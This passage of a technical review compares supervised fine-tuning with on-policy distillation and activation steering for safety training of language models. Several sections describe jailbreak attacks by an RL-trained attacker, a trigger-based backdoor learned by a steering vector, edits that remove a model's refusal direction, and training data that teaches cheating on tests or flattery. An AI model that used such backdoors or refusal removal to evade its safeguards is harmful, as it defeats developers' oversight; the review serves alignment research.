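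Two of their other baselines used SFT on responses that a model had revised after a judge criticized them using the constitution. A third used reinforcement learning with the judge's scores as the reward. None of the three helped with the nonsense questions, but neither SFT baseline was trained on the teacher's responses. Plain SFT on those responses would have been the obvious control and would have taken little extra work. The experiment shows surprising transfer in one small model, tested on 50 questions, but not that SFT would have failed. Kutasov and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would have, since the benefits of their SFT on constitution-guided advice carried over to situations unlike those in the training data.

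Two papers from June 2026 test similar methods more thoroughly. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read images as well as text. The first attempt, which was close to Baseten's method, raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on one safety benchmark from 69% to 99% but made the model much less helpful. When asked about training elephants for circuses, the original model described and criticised the methods, while the trained model opened with a refusal.

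Wen and colleagues trace this to the teacher, which wrote shorter and more cautious responses when the constitution was in its prompt. The reverse divergence then exaggerated the caution, much as it raised the refusal rate in the example with two kinds of request. Adding the forward divergence where the teacher was uncertain restored most of the helpfulness but lost the gain in safety. *EOPSA* (2026), which distils refusal guidelines, identifies two more problems. The teacher's guidance becomes unreliable late in a response that began badly, and the guidelines change the teacher's style, so the training signal on many tokens has little to do with safety.

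Wen and colleagues' solution was to fine-tune the teacher before using it. With the constitution in its prompt, the teacher learned from a mixture of the original model's ordinary responses and safer ones that stronger models had drafted. The table shows how often judges preferred each trained version of Qwen3-VL-4B to the original model:

| Training | Preferred for safety | Preferred for helpfulness |
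|---|---|---|
| On-policy, constitution in the teacher's prompt | 64.5% | 25.0% |
| SFT without the constitution | 59.6% | 56.5% |
| On-policy, with the SFT model as teacher | 62.1% | 62.7% |
| On-policy, fine-tuned teacher with the constitution | 77.8% | 81.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative because both students learned from their own text and only one teacher had the constitution. The constitution made a large difference for this model. On InternVL-3.5-8B, it raised safety from 79.3% to 84.2% and slightly lowered helpfulness, while SFT alone reached 77.7% for safety and 78.9% for helpfulness. The on-policy stage took about 416 GPU-hours, compared with 24 for SFT, so a fair comparison would also let the SFT run use more data.

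Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, put a written safety policy in the teacher's prompt and trained text models with the reverse divergence on their own responses. GPT-5.4, a strong OpenAI model, wrote the harmful requests for training. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Method | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered | Average on knowledge, science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
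| None | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| SFT | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

PolicyAlign and SFT blocked nearly the same share of attacks, but SFT caused more needless refusals and damaged other abilities. The model that wrote the requests also wrote the SFT responses, rather than Qwen with the policy in its prompt. Training on another model's writing can cause this kind of damage by itself, as Irpan and colleagues found when they fine-tuned Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

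The choice of requests mattered at least as much as the loss. Wu and colleagues kept the requests where the policy changed the model's behaviour most, measured by how much more probability the student assigned to its own response than to the teacher's. When they chose requests at random, 26% and 28% of attacks succeeded on two sets of jailbreaks, compared with 14% and 18% after SFT. If the SFT run didn't use the same selection, PolicyAlign's small lead in safety may come entirely from its better requests. Running SFT on responses to the selected requests from Qwen with the policy in its prompt would remove the differences in both the requests and the source of the responses.

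## Whether it matters that the model learns from its own samples

In both PolicyAlign and on-policy context distillation, the student generated its own training text. If that explains their advantage over SFT, the special losses may matter less than they seem to, and SFT on fresh samples from the student might do nearly as well.

Text from another model often has wording that the model being trained would be unlikely to produce. Text that the model itself wrote before training becomes outdated only as training changes the model. Many comparisons change both how familiar the wording is and how recently the text was sampled.

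### How small errors can grow

If a model trained on demonstrations has a 1% chance at each token of writing something that no demonstration would contain, then 63% of its 100-token responses (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and over 99% of its 500-token responses will include at least one such departure. Thinking Machines worries that after off-policy training, each departure makes further errors more likely. When a model trains on its own samples, its departures appear in training, and a teacher can show it what to do next.

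This argument comes from research on imitation learning, and it is strongest for a system trained only on demonstrations. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text in which people make mistakes and correct them, so it may recover from its own mistakes without specific training. If the argument is right, training on a model's own samples should help more when responses are long.

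### Three results in favour

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of context distillation with a different context for each question. The teacher is the model with an example answer to that question in its prompt. The student sees only the question and writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

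In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The SFT baseline trained on questions and answers that GPT-5 wrote from Wikipedia articles. The researchers also asked indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
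| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

But the teacher's prompt contained both the article and the answer, while the SFT data contained only the answer. The student gave fully correct answers 75% of the time when the teacher saw only the article, and did even worse when the teacher saw only the answer. On-policy training therefore did worse than SFT when both used the same information. The nine-point lead depends on the extra information, so it is weak evidence that learning from its own samples helps the model.

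A better test used a different task, turning users' requests into software commands. Shenfeld and colleagues trained two students on fixed responses from the teacher, one by SFT and one by matching the teacher's full probabilities. Both did better than a student trained by SFT on the original demonstrations, but worse than the on-policy student. This comparison controls for the teacher's knowledge but not for changes in the teacher, whose weights were a running average of the student's during on-policy training. Fixed responses don't reflect those changes, and on-policy training also did worse when the researchers froze the teacher.

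Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let a model attempt a programming problem and then gave it feedback, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same problem. The teacher is the same model with the feedback in its prompt, and it scores the attempt token by token. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Programming | Average on other tests |
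|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful responses | 42.7% | 41.4% |
| RL with a pass-or-fail reward | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 48.8% | 42.4% |

A changing teacher can't explain the gap here, because self-distillation also reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher. However, the SFT model learned only from the sampled tokens in successful responses, while the self-distilled model also learned from its failed responses and from the teacher's probabilities for many alternative tokens. Replacing this token-level feedback with a single score per response reduced the self-distilled model's accuracy. RL also trained on the model's own samples but did no better than SFT on the programming problems. Training and testing used the same 131 problems, with half the test cases hidden during training, so the programming scores are little evidence of generalisation.

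The third result is from *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, May 2026), which proposed an on-policy alternative to BCT called OPCT. The student answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model scores that answer as if it were a response to the clean prompt. Averaged over three models, the rate of giving a wrong answer that the user had suggested fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with OPCT.

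Both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then used RL to train an attacker against each defended model. According to their table of results, the attacker succeeded on 17%, 12% and 0% of harmful requests after BCT and on 0%, 1% and 0% after OPCT. (Their text gives 12% and 4% for the first two models after BCT.)

The jailbreak comparison is hard to interpret because BCT and OPCT used different training settings. BCT's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for all three models, ten times OPCT's. BCT also trained on one fixed response to each of 100 harmful prompts, whereas OPCT, for the smallest model, sampled eight responses per prompt in each of 18 passes, or 14,400 in all. The BCT run for gpt-oss-20b was probably badly tuned, since the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, compared with 88.4% after OPCT. After BCT, the same model resisted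 every attack but also refused many requests needlessly.

For sycophancy, SFT's learning rate was 10⁻⁵, but the paper gives OPCT's as 5 × 10⁻⁶ in one place and 5 × 10⁻⁵ in another.

Han and colleagues also trained models to mention safety facts, such as that whole cherry tomatoes are dangerous for toddlers, and tested them on different kinds of hazard. OPCT did better than SFT on two of three models and about as well on the third. For two of the models, SFT had three responses per prompt and OPCT had only one, so more training text can't explain OPCT's results on those models. This time, though, OPCT had the higher learning rate on those two, again by a factor of ten.

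### What the direction of the KL divergence changes

With the forward KL divergence, the gradient at a token's logit is p − q, as in SFT, where p is the student's probability for the token and q the teacher's. With the reverse divergence, which on-policy methods often use, it is

p · [log(p/q) − KL(student‖teacher)]

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, each a single token. In the first case, both are good and the teacher gives them equally often, but the student hardly ever gives B. In the second, B is bad, and the student gives it half the time while the teacher almost never does.

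| Case | Teacher's probability of B | Student's probability of B | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student misses a good answer | 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.49 | −0.045 |
| Student gives a bad answer | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.3 |

A negative gradient makes B more likely. The forward divergence gives gradients of about the same size in both cases. The reverse divergence gives only a tiny gradient toward the answer the student is missing, because of the factor p, but a large one against the bad answer. That large gradient grows without limit as the teacher's probability for the bad answer approaches zero.

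The source of the text should therefore matter more for the reverse divergence. Its gradient is weak on tokens that the student would rarely write, and the teacher's text contains many of these. The student's own text leads to contexts where the student favours tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, and there the gradient is strong.

### Changing one factor at a time

In September 2026, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* reported experiments that varied the source of the text, the direction of the divergence and the learning rate separately. The students were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the teachers were larger models from the same families, trained on each task and then frozen. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

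The table shows accuracy on the medical questions for the Llama student, averaged over three runs:

| Divergence and source of text | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, teacher's text | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Forward, student's text | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Reverse, teacher's text | 5.7% | 46.0% |
| Reverse, student's text | 69.3% | 59.3% |

The 5.7% figure varied a lot between runs, but the pattern fits the gradients. With the forward divergence and the lower rate, the source of the text made almost no difference, while the reverse divergence worked well only on the student's text. Across the three tasks, the best average was 73% with the teacher's text and 72% with the student's.

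The first row is the closest to SFT, although it used the teacher's full probabilities. On Countdown, the researchers repeated the comparison with one sampled token at each position, which is closer still to SFT, and found the same overall pattern. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows at the lower learning rate would find that the two methods performed equally well. Comparing the last row with the third would make the student's own text seem essential.

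Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, the Llama students' average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11 to 14 points, regardless of the source of the training text. The pattern also held for a harder mathematics task, where teacher responses averaged 622 tokens, compared with 94 to 135 in the main tasks. The average score on unrelated tests stayed at about 41% at the lower rate and fell to between 34% and 36% at the higher one.

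The student's own text did help with harder problems. Students trained on Countdown with three numbers were tested on a harder version with four, and those trained on text closer to their own scored 10% to 15% higher, whichever divergence was used. This is the most relevant result for alignment, where a method has to generalise beyond its training examples. But the advantage did not reliably last when the researchers then trained the students on four-number problems with RL. The best final results came from students that had started with the teacher's text.

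On the mathematics task with longer responses, training on the student's text with the reverse divergence gave the best score. The argument about growing errors predicts this result, but the researchers ran each condition only once.

In another experiment, the teacher was instructed to reason in Spanish. Students picked up the habit almost completely in every condition except when trained with the reverse divergence on their own text. When a student begins in English, the teacher also assigns English a high probability from there, and the reverse divergence doesn't require the student to learn the Spanish alternatives. This resistance could be useful to a developer if the habit is accidental, but not if it is the behaviour they want to teach.

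### On-policy students can inherit forgetting

If learning from its own samples protected a model from forgetting, it should do so with any teacher. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, tested this in October 2026. They first trained models on mathematics, either by SFT on fixed reference solutions or by RL with a reward for correct answers. They then used each trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. These students learned from their own samples with the reverse divergence, so only the teacher differed. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on mathematics and then on seven other tests:

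| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference solutions | +9.8, −4.5 | +14.9, −2.9 | +16.0, −2.8 |
| Own samples, SFT-trained teacher | +2.2, −2.7 | +8.9, −2.2 | +13.0, −4.1 |
| RL | +6.5, +0.2 | +10.0, +0.7 | +14.1, +0.8 |
| Own samples, RL-trained teacher | +6.2, −0.2 | +10.8, 0.0 | +14.2, +0.8 |

Students trained on their own text still forgot a good deal when their teacher had been trained with SFT, and the Qwen3-8B student forgot more than its teacher had. Students forgot almost nothing when the teacher had been trained with RL.

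Xu and colleagues also measured how much training changed each model's next-token probabilities and divided the change on the other tests by the change on mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, this ratio was 0.43 after SFT and 0.39 for the SFT-trained model's student. It was 0.07 both after RL and for the RL-trained model's student. The students had changed in the same way as their teachers.

On-policy sampling may still matter, because the RL-trained teachers had learned from their own samples. Perhaps it matters most when a model first discovers a new behaviour, since learning from its own samples leads it to a solution close to what it already does. Once such a teacher exists, training on its fixed responses might pass the behaviour on just as well. The output-matched control would test this directly by running SFT on the RL-trained model's responses and comparing the result with the last row of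 the table.

A student trained on its own samples doesn't necessarily generalise as well as its teacher. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (November 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues began with a small model trained on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. They used RL to train a teacher on problems of 11 to 14 steps, then used that teacher to train a student on the student's own samples. The student gained 93% to 96% as much as the teacher on the 11- to 14-step problems, but only 76% to 86% as much on problems of 15 to 17 steps, which neither had trained on.

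The pattern was worse in Qwen3-8B. After on-policy distillation from teachers trained by RL on mathematics, it reached 97% of their scores on the easier tests but fell 8.6 points below its original score on harder competition problems, where the teachers had fallen by 11.4 points. Part of that fall results from how Wang and colleagues sorted the tests, because they counted a test as in-distribution only if all three teachers had kept at least 97% of the original score.

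Qwen3-32B, a stronger teacher, was generally better than Qwen3-8B on the harder tests, but the student still ended 3 points below its original score. Combining broader training data with a capable teacher removed the loss. The main comparisons are with RL, so they can't show whether SFT on the same teachers' responses would generalise better or worse. The results do show that a student can imitate its teacher almost perfectly on familiar problems and still lose ability on harder ones, even when the student writes all the text.

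### Training on another model's outputs

SFT often damages a model when the model didn't write the responses itself. For one task, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry answers written by GPT-4o. Its average score on six general tests fell from 65.5% to 53.4% after this training, but only to 64.5% after on-policy self-distillation.

In the software command task, SFT seems to have changed how the model responded more than what it knew. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 74.3% to 49.8%, while its general knowledge score fell only from 71.7% to 70.2%. The researchers then trained the SFT model on its own responses to general prompts, with the original model as teacher. Its average over the six tests rose from 56.0% to 63.7%, close to its level before SFT, and it kept its new skill.

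Fine-tuning on responses with good content can still harm a model if their form differs from its own. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical answers with no reasoning. Its responses became 29% shorter and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. With the same data, on-policy self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%, because the teacher still reasoned in the model's usual way. SFT on the teacher's responses would also have preserved the reasoning, so this result favours training on responses in the model's own style, whether or not they are newly sampled during training.

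SFT pushes the student hard towards wording it was unlikely to produce, as with the alignment data in *Selective Generalization*, even where the student's own answer would have been equally good. When the student trains on its own unfiltered samples, the updates average to zero at the start of training. A filter or a better-informed teacher then changes that average only where it favours different outputs.

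Even so, training on another model's text doesn't have to cause much forgetting. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, the students also trained on text from a different model, their teacher, and lost little at the lower learning rate. Nor does training a model on its own text guarantee that it won't forget, since BCT trained gpt-oss-20b on its own responses to clean prompts. The damage seems to depend on both the text and the size of the training steps. Wrong answers in the training text are a separate problem, and may explain much of the accuracy Gemini lost after training on answers from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

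The choice of learning rate therefore affects how much weight to give each comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues tried three rates for both SFT and their own method, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, but chose the settings that did best on the new task, regardless of the effect on other abilities. This makes the comparison fair for learning the task but weaker for forgetting. Hübotter and colleagues list settings for their method and for RL, but not for the SFT control. Han and colleagues used one SFT rate per task for all their models, which suggests little tuning.

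*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* has the most informative comparison. On Countdown, it trained students on either the teacher's text or their own, at learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁵. At nearly every rate, the students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less.

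## Steering vectors and weight updates: how far one can replace the other

Every method so far changes a model's weights. Activation steering instead changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding the same vector to them on every input. If a fine-tuning run did little more than add such a vector, steering and SFT would be two ways of making the same change.

### Making a steering vector

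Researchers usually start from two sets of prompts, one that brings out a behaviour and one that doesn't. They run the model on both and subtract the average activations:

v = average of h with the behaviour − average of h without it

Suppose two requests for a short answer give activations of (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two requests for a long answer give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so the vector v for brevity is their difference, (3, 1). In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) take the activations at the last token of the user's turn and scale v to length 1, which gives a direction d for each layer.

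*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only the source of the activations, not the way the vector was applied, and found that the success of steering changed substantially. The best vectors came from positions where the model was about to produce the behaviour. Even a good vector can be unreliable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector weakened, failed or had the opposite effect on some inputs.

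There are three common ways to use a direction d:

- Add it: h + αd
- Remove it: h − d(d · h)
- Amplify it: h + a·d(d · h)

If d is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), adding d gives (4, 4), removing it gives (0, 4), and amplifying it with a = 0.5 gives (4.5, 4). If h is (0, 4), the feature is absent, so adding d produces it, but removing or amplifying d has no effect.

### When a weight change acts like a fixed vector

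Many layers compute Wz + b, where z is the input, W a weight matrix and b a constant vector called the bias. Adding a steering vector v to the output gives Wz + (b + v), which is the same as changing the bias to b + v. Training v to make target responses more likely is therefore SFT with every other weight frozen. Llama and many other current models have no bias at these points, so a developer has to add one. Glass and colleagues point out that an added constant can't be folded into W itself. Removing a direction, given by a unit vector d, only multiplies the output by a fixed matrix, so it can be done by changing W to W − ddᵀW.

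Changing W by ΔW shifts the output by ΔW·z, which depends on the input. If z̄ is the average input, we can split the shift into two parts:

ΔW·z = ΔW·z̄ + ΔW·(z − z̄)

The shift in activations that a weight update causes can be split into a part that is the same for every input, which acts as a steering vector, and a part that varies with the input. For an activation later in the network, a small weight change Δθ causes a shift of roughly J(x)Δθ, where J(x) is the activation's sensitivity to each weight on input x. A fixed vector can replace the weight change only if this product is nearly the same for all inputs.

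With rank-1 LoRA, the weight update ΔW is baᵀ, so the shift on input z is b(a · z). *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which studies image generators, describes this as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. If a · z is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on three prompts, adding b to each is a good approximation. But if a · z is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the average shift is zero, and no fixed vector approximates the shifts well.

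### How well steering matches full fine-tuning

For any single input, some vector makes steering match fine-tuning exactly. It is the difference between the two models' hidden states:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

In the 2025 blog post *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, Adila and Cooper call δ, the difference between the fine-tuned and original hidden states, the oracle. Adding δ to the original hidden state just replaces it with the fine-tuned one, and computing δ requires the fine-tuned model, so the oracle has no practical use as a method. But it can be used to test how simple a rule could produce δ from the original hidden state. The oracle vectors lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. Even so, when they replaced the vectors with the best linear function of the hidden state, the model's output probabilities were often further from the fine-tuned model's than with ReFT, an existing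 method that trains a low-rank adjustment to the feed-forward output.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, use the same idea to decide where to intervene. The feed-forward part of a block computes hidden units m and multiplies them by an output matrix. Fine-tuning that matrix adds a term ΔW·m. Steering before the feed-forward part has no direct counterpart to this term. Steering after it can supply the term, but the adjustment can depend only on the feed-forward output. The researchers recommend steering at the end of the block, where the adjustment can depend on the whole residual stream.

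Adding a fixed vector v to a block's feed-forward output F has the same effect as adding v after the block has summed F with its other contents x, because x + (F + v) equals (x + F) + v. The location matters only if the adjustment depends on the activation it modifies.

Their main method is of that kind. At the end of every layer it replaces h with h + W₂W₁h, where W₁ and W₂ are thin matrices of rank 8. On six tests of reading, reasoning and mathematics, it came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full SFT on average, while training 0.04% of the parameters. They also tried training one fixed vector per layer. The table shows the average difference from full SFT, in percentage points:

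| Model | LoRA | Rank-8 steering | Fixed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The headline result therefore doesn't apply to steering vectors in the usual sense. Fixed vectors did surprisingly well for their size, trailing SFT by only 1.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but the gap depended on the task. On ListOps, where the model evaluates nested operations on lists of numbers, fixed vectors in Qwen3 4B trailed SFT by 11.8 points. A constant shift can hardly teach a model a calculation whose steps change with the input.

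These scores also cover only the tasks the models trained on, and Adila and colleagues did not study side effects in any depth.

Some differences between the functions that steering and fine-tuning produce would remain even with perfect training. For example, a block that computes x + ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, has a slope of 2 for positive x and 1 for negative x. Suppose we want slopes of 3 and 2. Fine-tuning the weight on ReLU can change the first slope but not the second. Steering that multiplies the block's output changes both by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2 to 1. Combining the two methods can produce the desired slopes, since halving the weight on ReLU gives 1.5 and 1, and doubling the output then gives 3 and 2.

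The researchers therefore trained weights and steering together, constraining the two kinds of update to be orthogonal. This raised Gemma's score on school mathematics to 24.4%, compared with 23.4% for full SFT. On pronoun resolution, joint training scored 50.9% and full SFT scored 51.4%, so the extra flexibility did not always help.

### When LoRA learns one direction

For some behaviours, fine-tuning seems to learn little more than a steering vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where SFT generalises surprisingly. In one, a model learns to pick the risky option in choices that never use the word "risky", and afterwards describes itself as a risk-taker. In another, a model learns the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and can then name the city.

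They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA in the feed-forward part of a single layer, which worked at least as well on these tasks as LoRA in every layer. Then they recorded the vector that LoRA added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along one line, with cosine similarities close to 1 in absolute value.

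That shows the vectors share a direction, but their strength and even their sign could still vary. So the researchers averaged the vectors and added the result to the original model as a constant. In a task about identifying a mathematical function, this reproduced much of the generalisation, though less reliably than LoRA. Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better. In the function and city tasks, however, the researchers added the trained vector only at the code name, so the shift was not constant across the text.

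The hardest case was a backdoor, where the model should take risks only if a trigger appears in the prompt. A vector added at the last token of every prompt learned this almost perfectly on new examples of the trained kind. Adding the same vector to every prompt can produce behavior that depends on the trigger because later layers are not linear. For example, if a later unit computes ReLU(h − 2), and h is 0.5 without the trigger and 1.5 with it, the unit outputs 0 in both cases. Adding 1 to h keeps the output at 0 without the trigger but raises it to 0.5 with the trigger. In Gemma, the effect depended on attention at the last token. Neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor.

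These results weaken one argument for steering, that it can learn a general concept while SFT learns only surface patterns, because here SFT learned the concept too, apparently in the same way. They also show that vectors with low cosine similarity can serve the same purpose. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function with different random seeds, the vectors had low similarity to one another.

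### Steering with the difference between two models

Contrastive weight steering applies the subtraction to weights instead of activations. Researchers sample answers to simple questions under a system prompt that asks for some trait, such as sycophancy, and again under a prompt that asks for its opposite. They remove the prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers. If the resulting weights are θ₊ and θ₋, the steered model has weights

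θ₀ + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

where θ₀ is the original model and k sets the strength. Each copy is the product of context distillation by SFT, so the method differs from SFT only in what it does with the results.

The subtraction removes whatever the two runs have in common. Suppose training on the sycophantic answers changes two weights by (3, 1), and training on the opposite answers changes them by (3, −1). The first weight affects length, and it changes equally in both runs because both sets of answers are short. The difference is (0, 2), which doesn't affect length.

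Weight steering's developers compared it with activation steering using persona vectors, which are differences in average activations for character traits. On sycophancy tests very different from the training questions, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing what the model said and not just its tone. When they steered models towards unethical behaviour, weight steering also generalised better to multiple-choice questions, and activation steering more often produced reasoning that was inconsistent with the final answer.

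This fits the earlier analysis. To stop agreeing with users, a model has to respond differently to different opinions, and a weight change can do that more flexibly than a constant vector. But the comparison included only one kind of activation steering, and the tests for side effects were narrow.

The comparison with ordinary SFT is less favourable to weight steering. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model never to refuse school mathematics questions, then tried to preserve its refusals using a small set of extremely harmful requests. They tested the model on harmful questions written in the style of school mathematics. Weight steering preserved the refusals, while activation steering on the same data did not, but mixing the refusals into the SFT data also generalised surprisingly far.

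An output-matched control on the distant sycophancy tests would show whether the subtraction does more than produce better SFT data.

### Training a model to imitate its steered self

A developer who doesn't want to keep steering a model can train an unsteered copy to give the same outputs as the steered version. In preventative steering, by contrast, the developer applies the vector to the model being trained.

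In Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, the teacher has a refusal direction added at one layer, at every token. It refuses almost everything, harmless requests included. The student answers 100 harmful prompts, eight times each, and training compares its next-token probabilities with the teacher's. The loss at each position is

Σ p(student) · log(p(student) / p(teacher))

but the sum covers only 50 tokens that the steering makes much more likely, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". The researchers wanted to leave the rest of the vocabulary alone. The results, averaged over seven safety tests and five tests of general ability, were:

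| Model | Harmful responses | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

The steered teachers themselves gave harmful responses less than 0.1% of the time, so the Llama students picked up little of their teachers' caution.

The loss may be part of the reason. It would be the reverse KL divergence, which is lowest when student and teacher agree, if it were summed over the whole vocabulary. Because it covers only 50 tokens, each term is instead lowest when the student's probability is the teacher's divided by e, or about 37% of it. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the loss pulls the student towards 0.33. Rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to 1 removes this effect. With that change, harmful responses from Qwen2.5-7B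 fell to 0.2%, but its general ability dropped by three points.

SFT on the steered model's responses would probably produce a more cautious student, because SFT on sampled responses minimises the forward divergence and would therefore aim for 0.9 in this example. Whether that student would also keep its other abilities is an open question, because none of the five alignment methods used as baselines in *SafeSteer* trains on the steered model's answers. In an ablation, restricting the loss to 50 tokens preserved up to four points of mathematics and coding ability at temperature 0. That benefit comes from the loss and would be available with any teacher.

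*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a steered teacher to improve reasoning. The model attempts 512 mathematics problems four times each. The steering vector is the average activation in attempts that reach the right answer within a token limit, minus the average in all other attempts. A frozen, steered copy of the model grades every token of the student's own solutions, using the forward divergence. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four competitions from 63.3% to 68.0%, while SFT lowered it to 59.9%. Training with the steered teacher beat SFT on all five models tested.

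The placebo tests are good evidence that the content of the vector mattered, since random, shuffled and reversed vectors all made the student worse. The SFT baseline is a much weaker comparison because it trained on reference solutions instead of the steered model's solutions. That may be why three of the five models lost more than a point after SFT. Fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled from the steered model would separate the effect of the vector from the effect of the loss.

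The best direct evidence on SFT with steered outputs still comes from Blank and colleagues, who found that students trained on a steered teacher's number sequences pick up the teacher's steering vector. With LoRA, the cosine similarity between the students' activation shifts and the vector soon passed 0.5, while with full fine-tuning it was lower but still above 0.3. Ordinary responses, which show the behaviour openly, should make the vector easier to recover.

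The recovery isn't complete, however. In the related experiments with prompted teachers, cancelling the student's learned vector removed more than half of the acquired preference, but not all of it. The optimiser also mattered, because a student trained with plain gradient descent reached about the same training loss as one trained with Adam, the usual optimiser, but did not acquire the preference. So two SFT runs on the same steered outputs can fit the data equally well even though only one passes on the trait.

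### Whether built-in steering survives fine-tuning

Because removing or amplifying a direction can be written into the weight matrices, a developer could release a model with the steering built in. Glass and colleagues tested whether it lasts, in work they first presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop as *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, either removing the refusal direction or amplifying a direction for brevity. Then they trained all the weights further, by SFT on general instructions or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that a model of human preferences rates highly. The averages were:

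| | Original | Steered | Steered, then SFT | Steered, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

SFT brought back most of the refusals, although only about 0.1% of its examples contained one. The SFT data had no comparable examples that opposed brevity, and the steering toward brevity mostly survived. Results varied widely between models. SOLAR-10.7B lost both kinds of steering completely, but the same SFT also raised refusals in the unsteered SOLAR from 60% to 79%, so reversing the edit doesn't account for all of the recovered refusals. The SFT and RLHF runs used different data, so the table can't show that RLHF inherently removes less of the steering.

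Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, even where the behaviour came back. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models work around the edit. But when a behaviour depends on many weights, it may recover without any special workaround. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 weights, and steering cuts one of them from 10 to 0. Gradient descent can restore the output by raising every weight by 0.1, which undoes only 1% of the edit. A developer therefore can't check that steering still works by looking for the edit in the weights.

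These results also do not show whether steering is more or less durable than SFT, because the researchers did not compare the steered models with models trained to behave the same way. Giving an output-matched SFT control the same further training would show which is more durable.

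## Adding a steering vector or a prompt during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data often teach a model behaviors the developer doesn't want. For example, solutions to coding problems may also teach it to cheat on tests, and helpful conversations may teach it to flatter. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting let the developer train on such data anyway. They keep the responses and loss of plain SFT and change only the model's state during training, by pushing it towards the trait the developer wants to avoid.

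### Supplying the trait from outside

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. It has three steps:

1. Make a steering vector v for the unwanted trait.
2. Fine-tune the model as usual, but add εv to the residual stream at one layer, at every token.
3. Remove the vector before using the model.

In effect, this is SFT on a model with one extra bias, which the developer later deletes.

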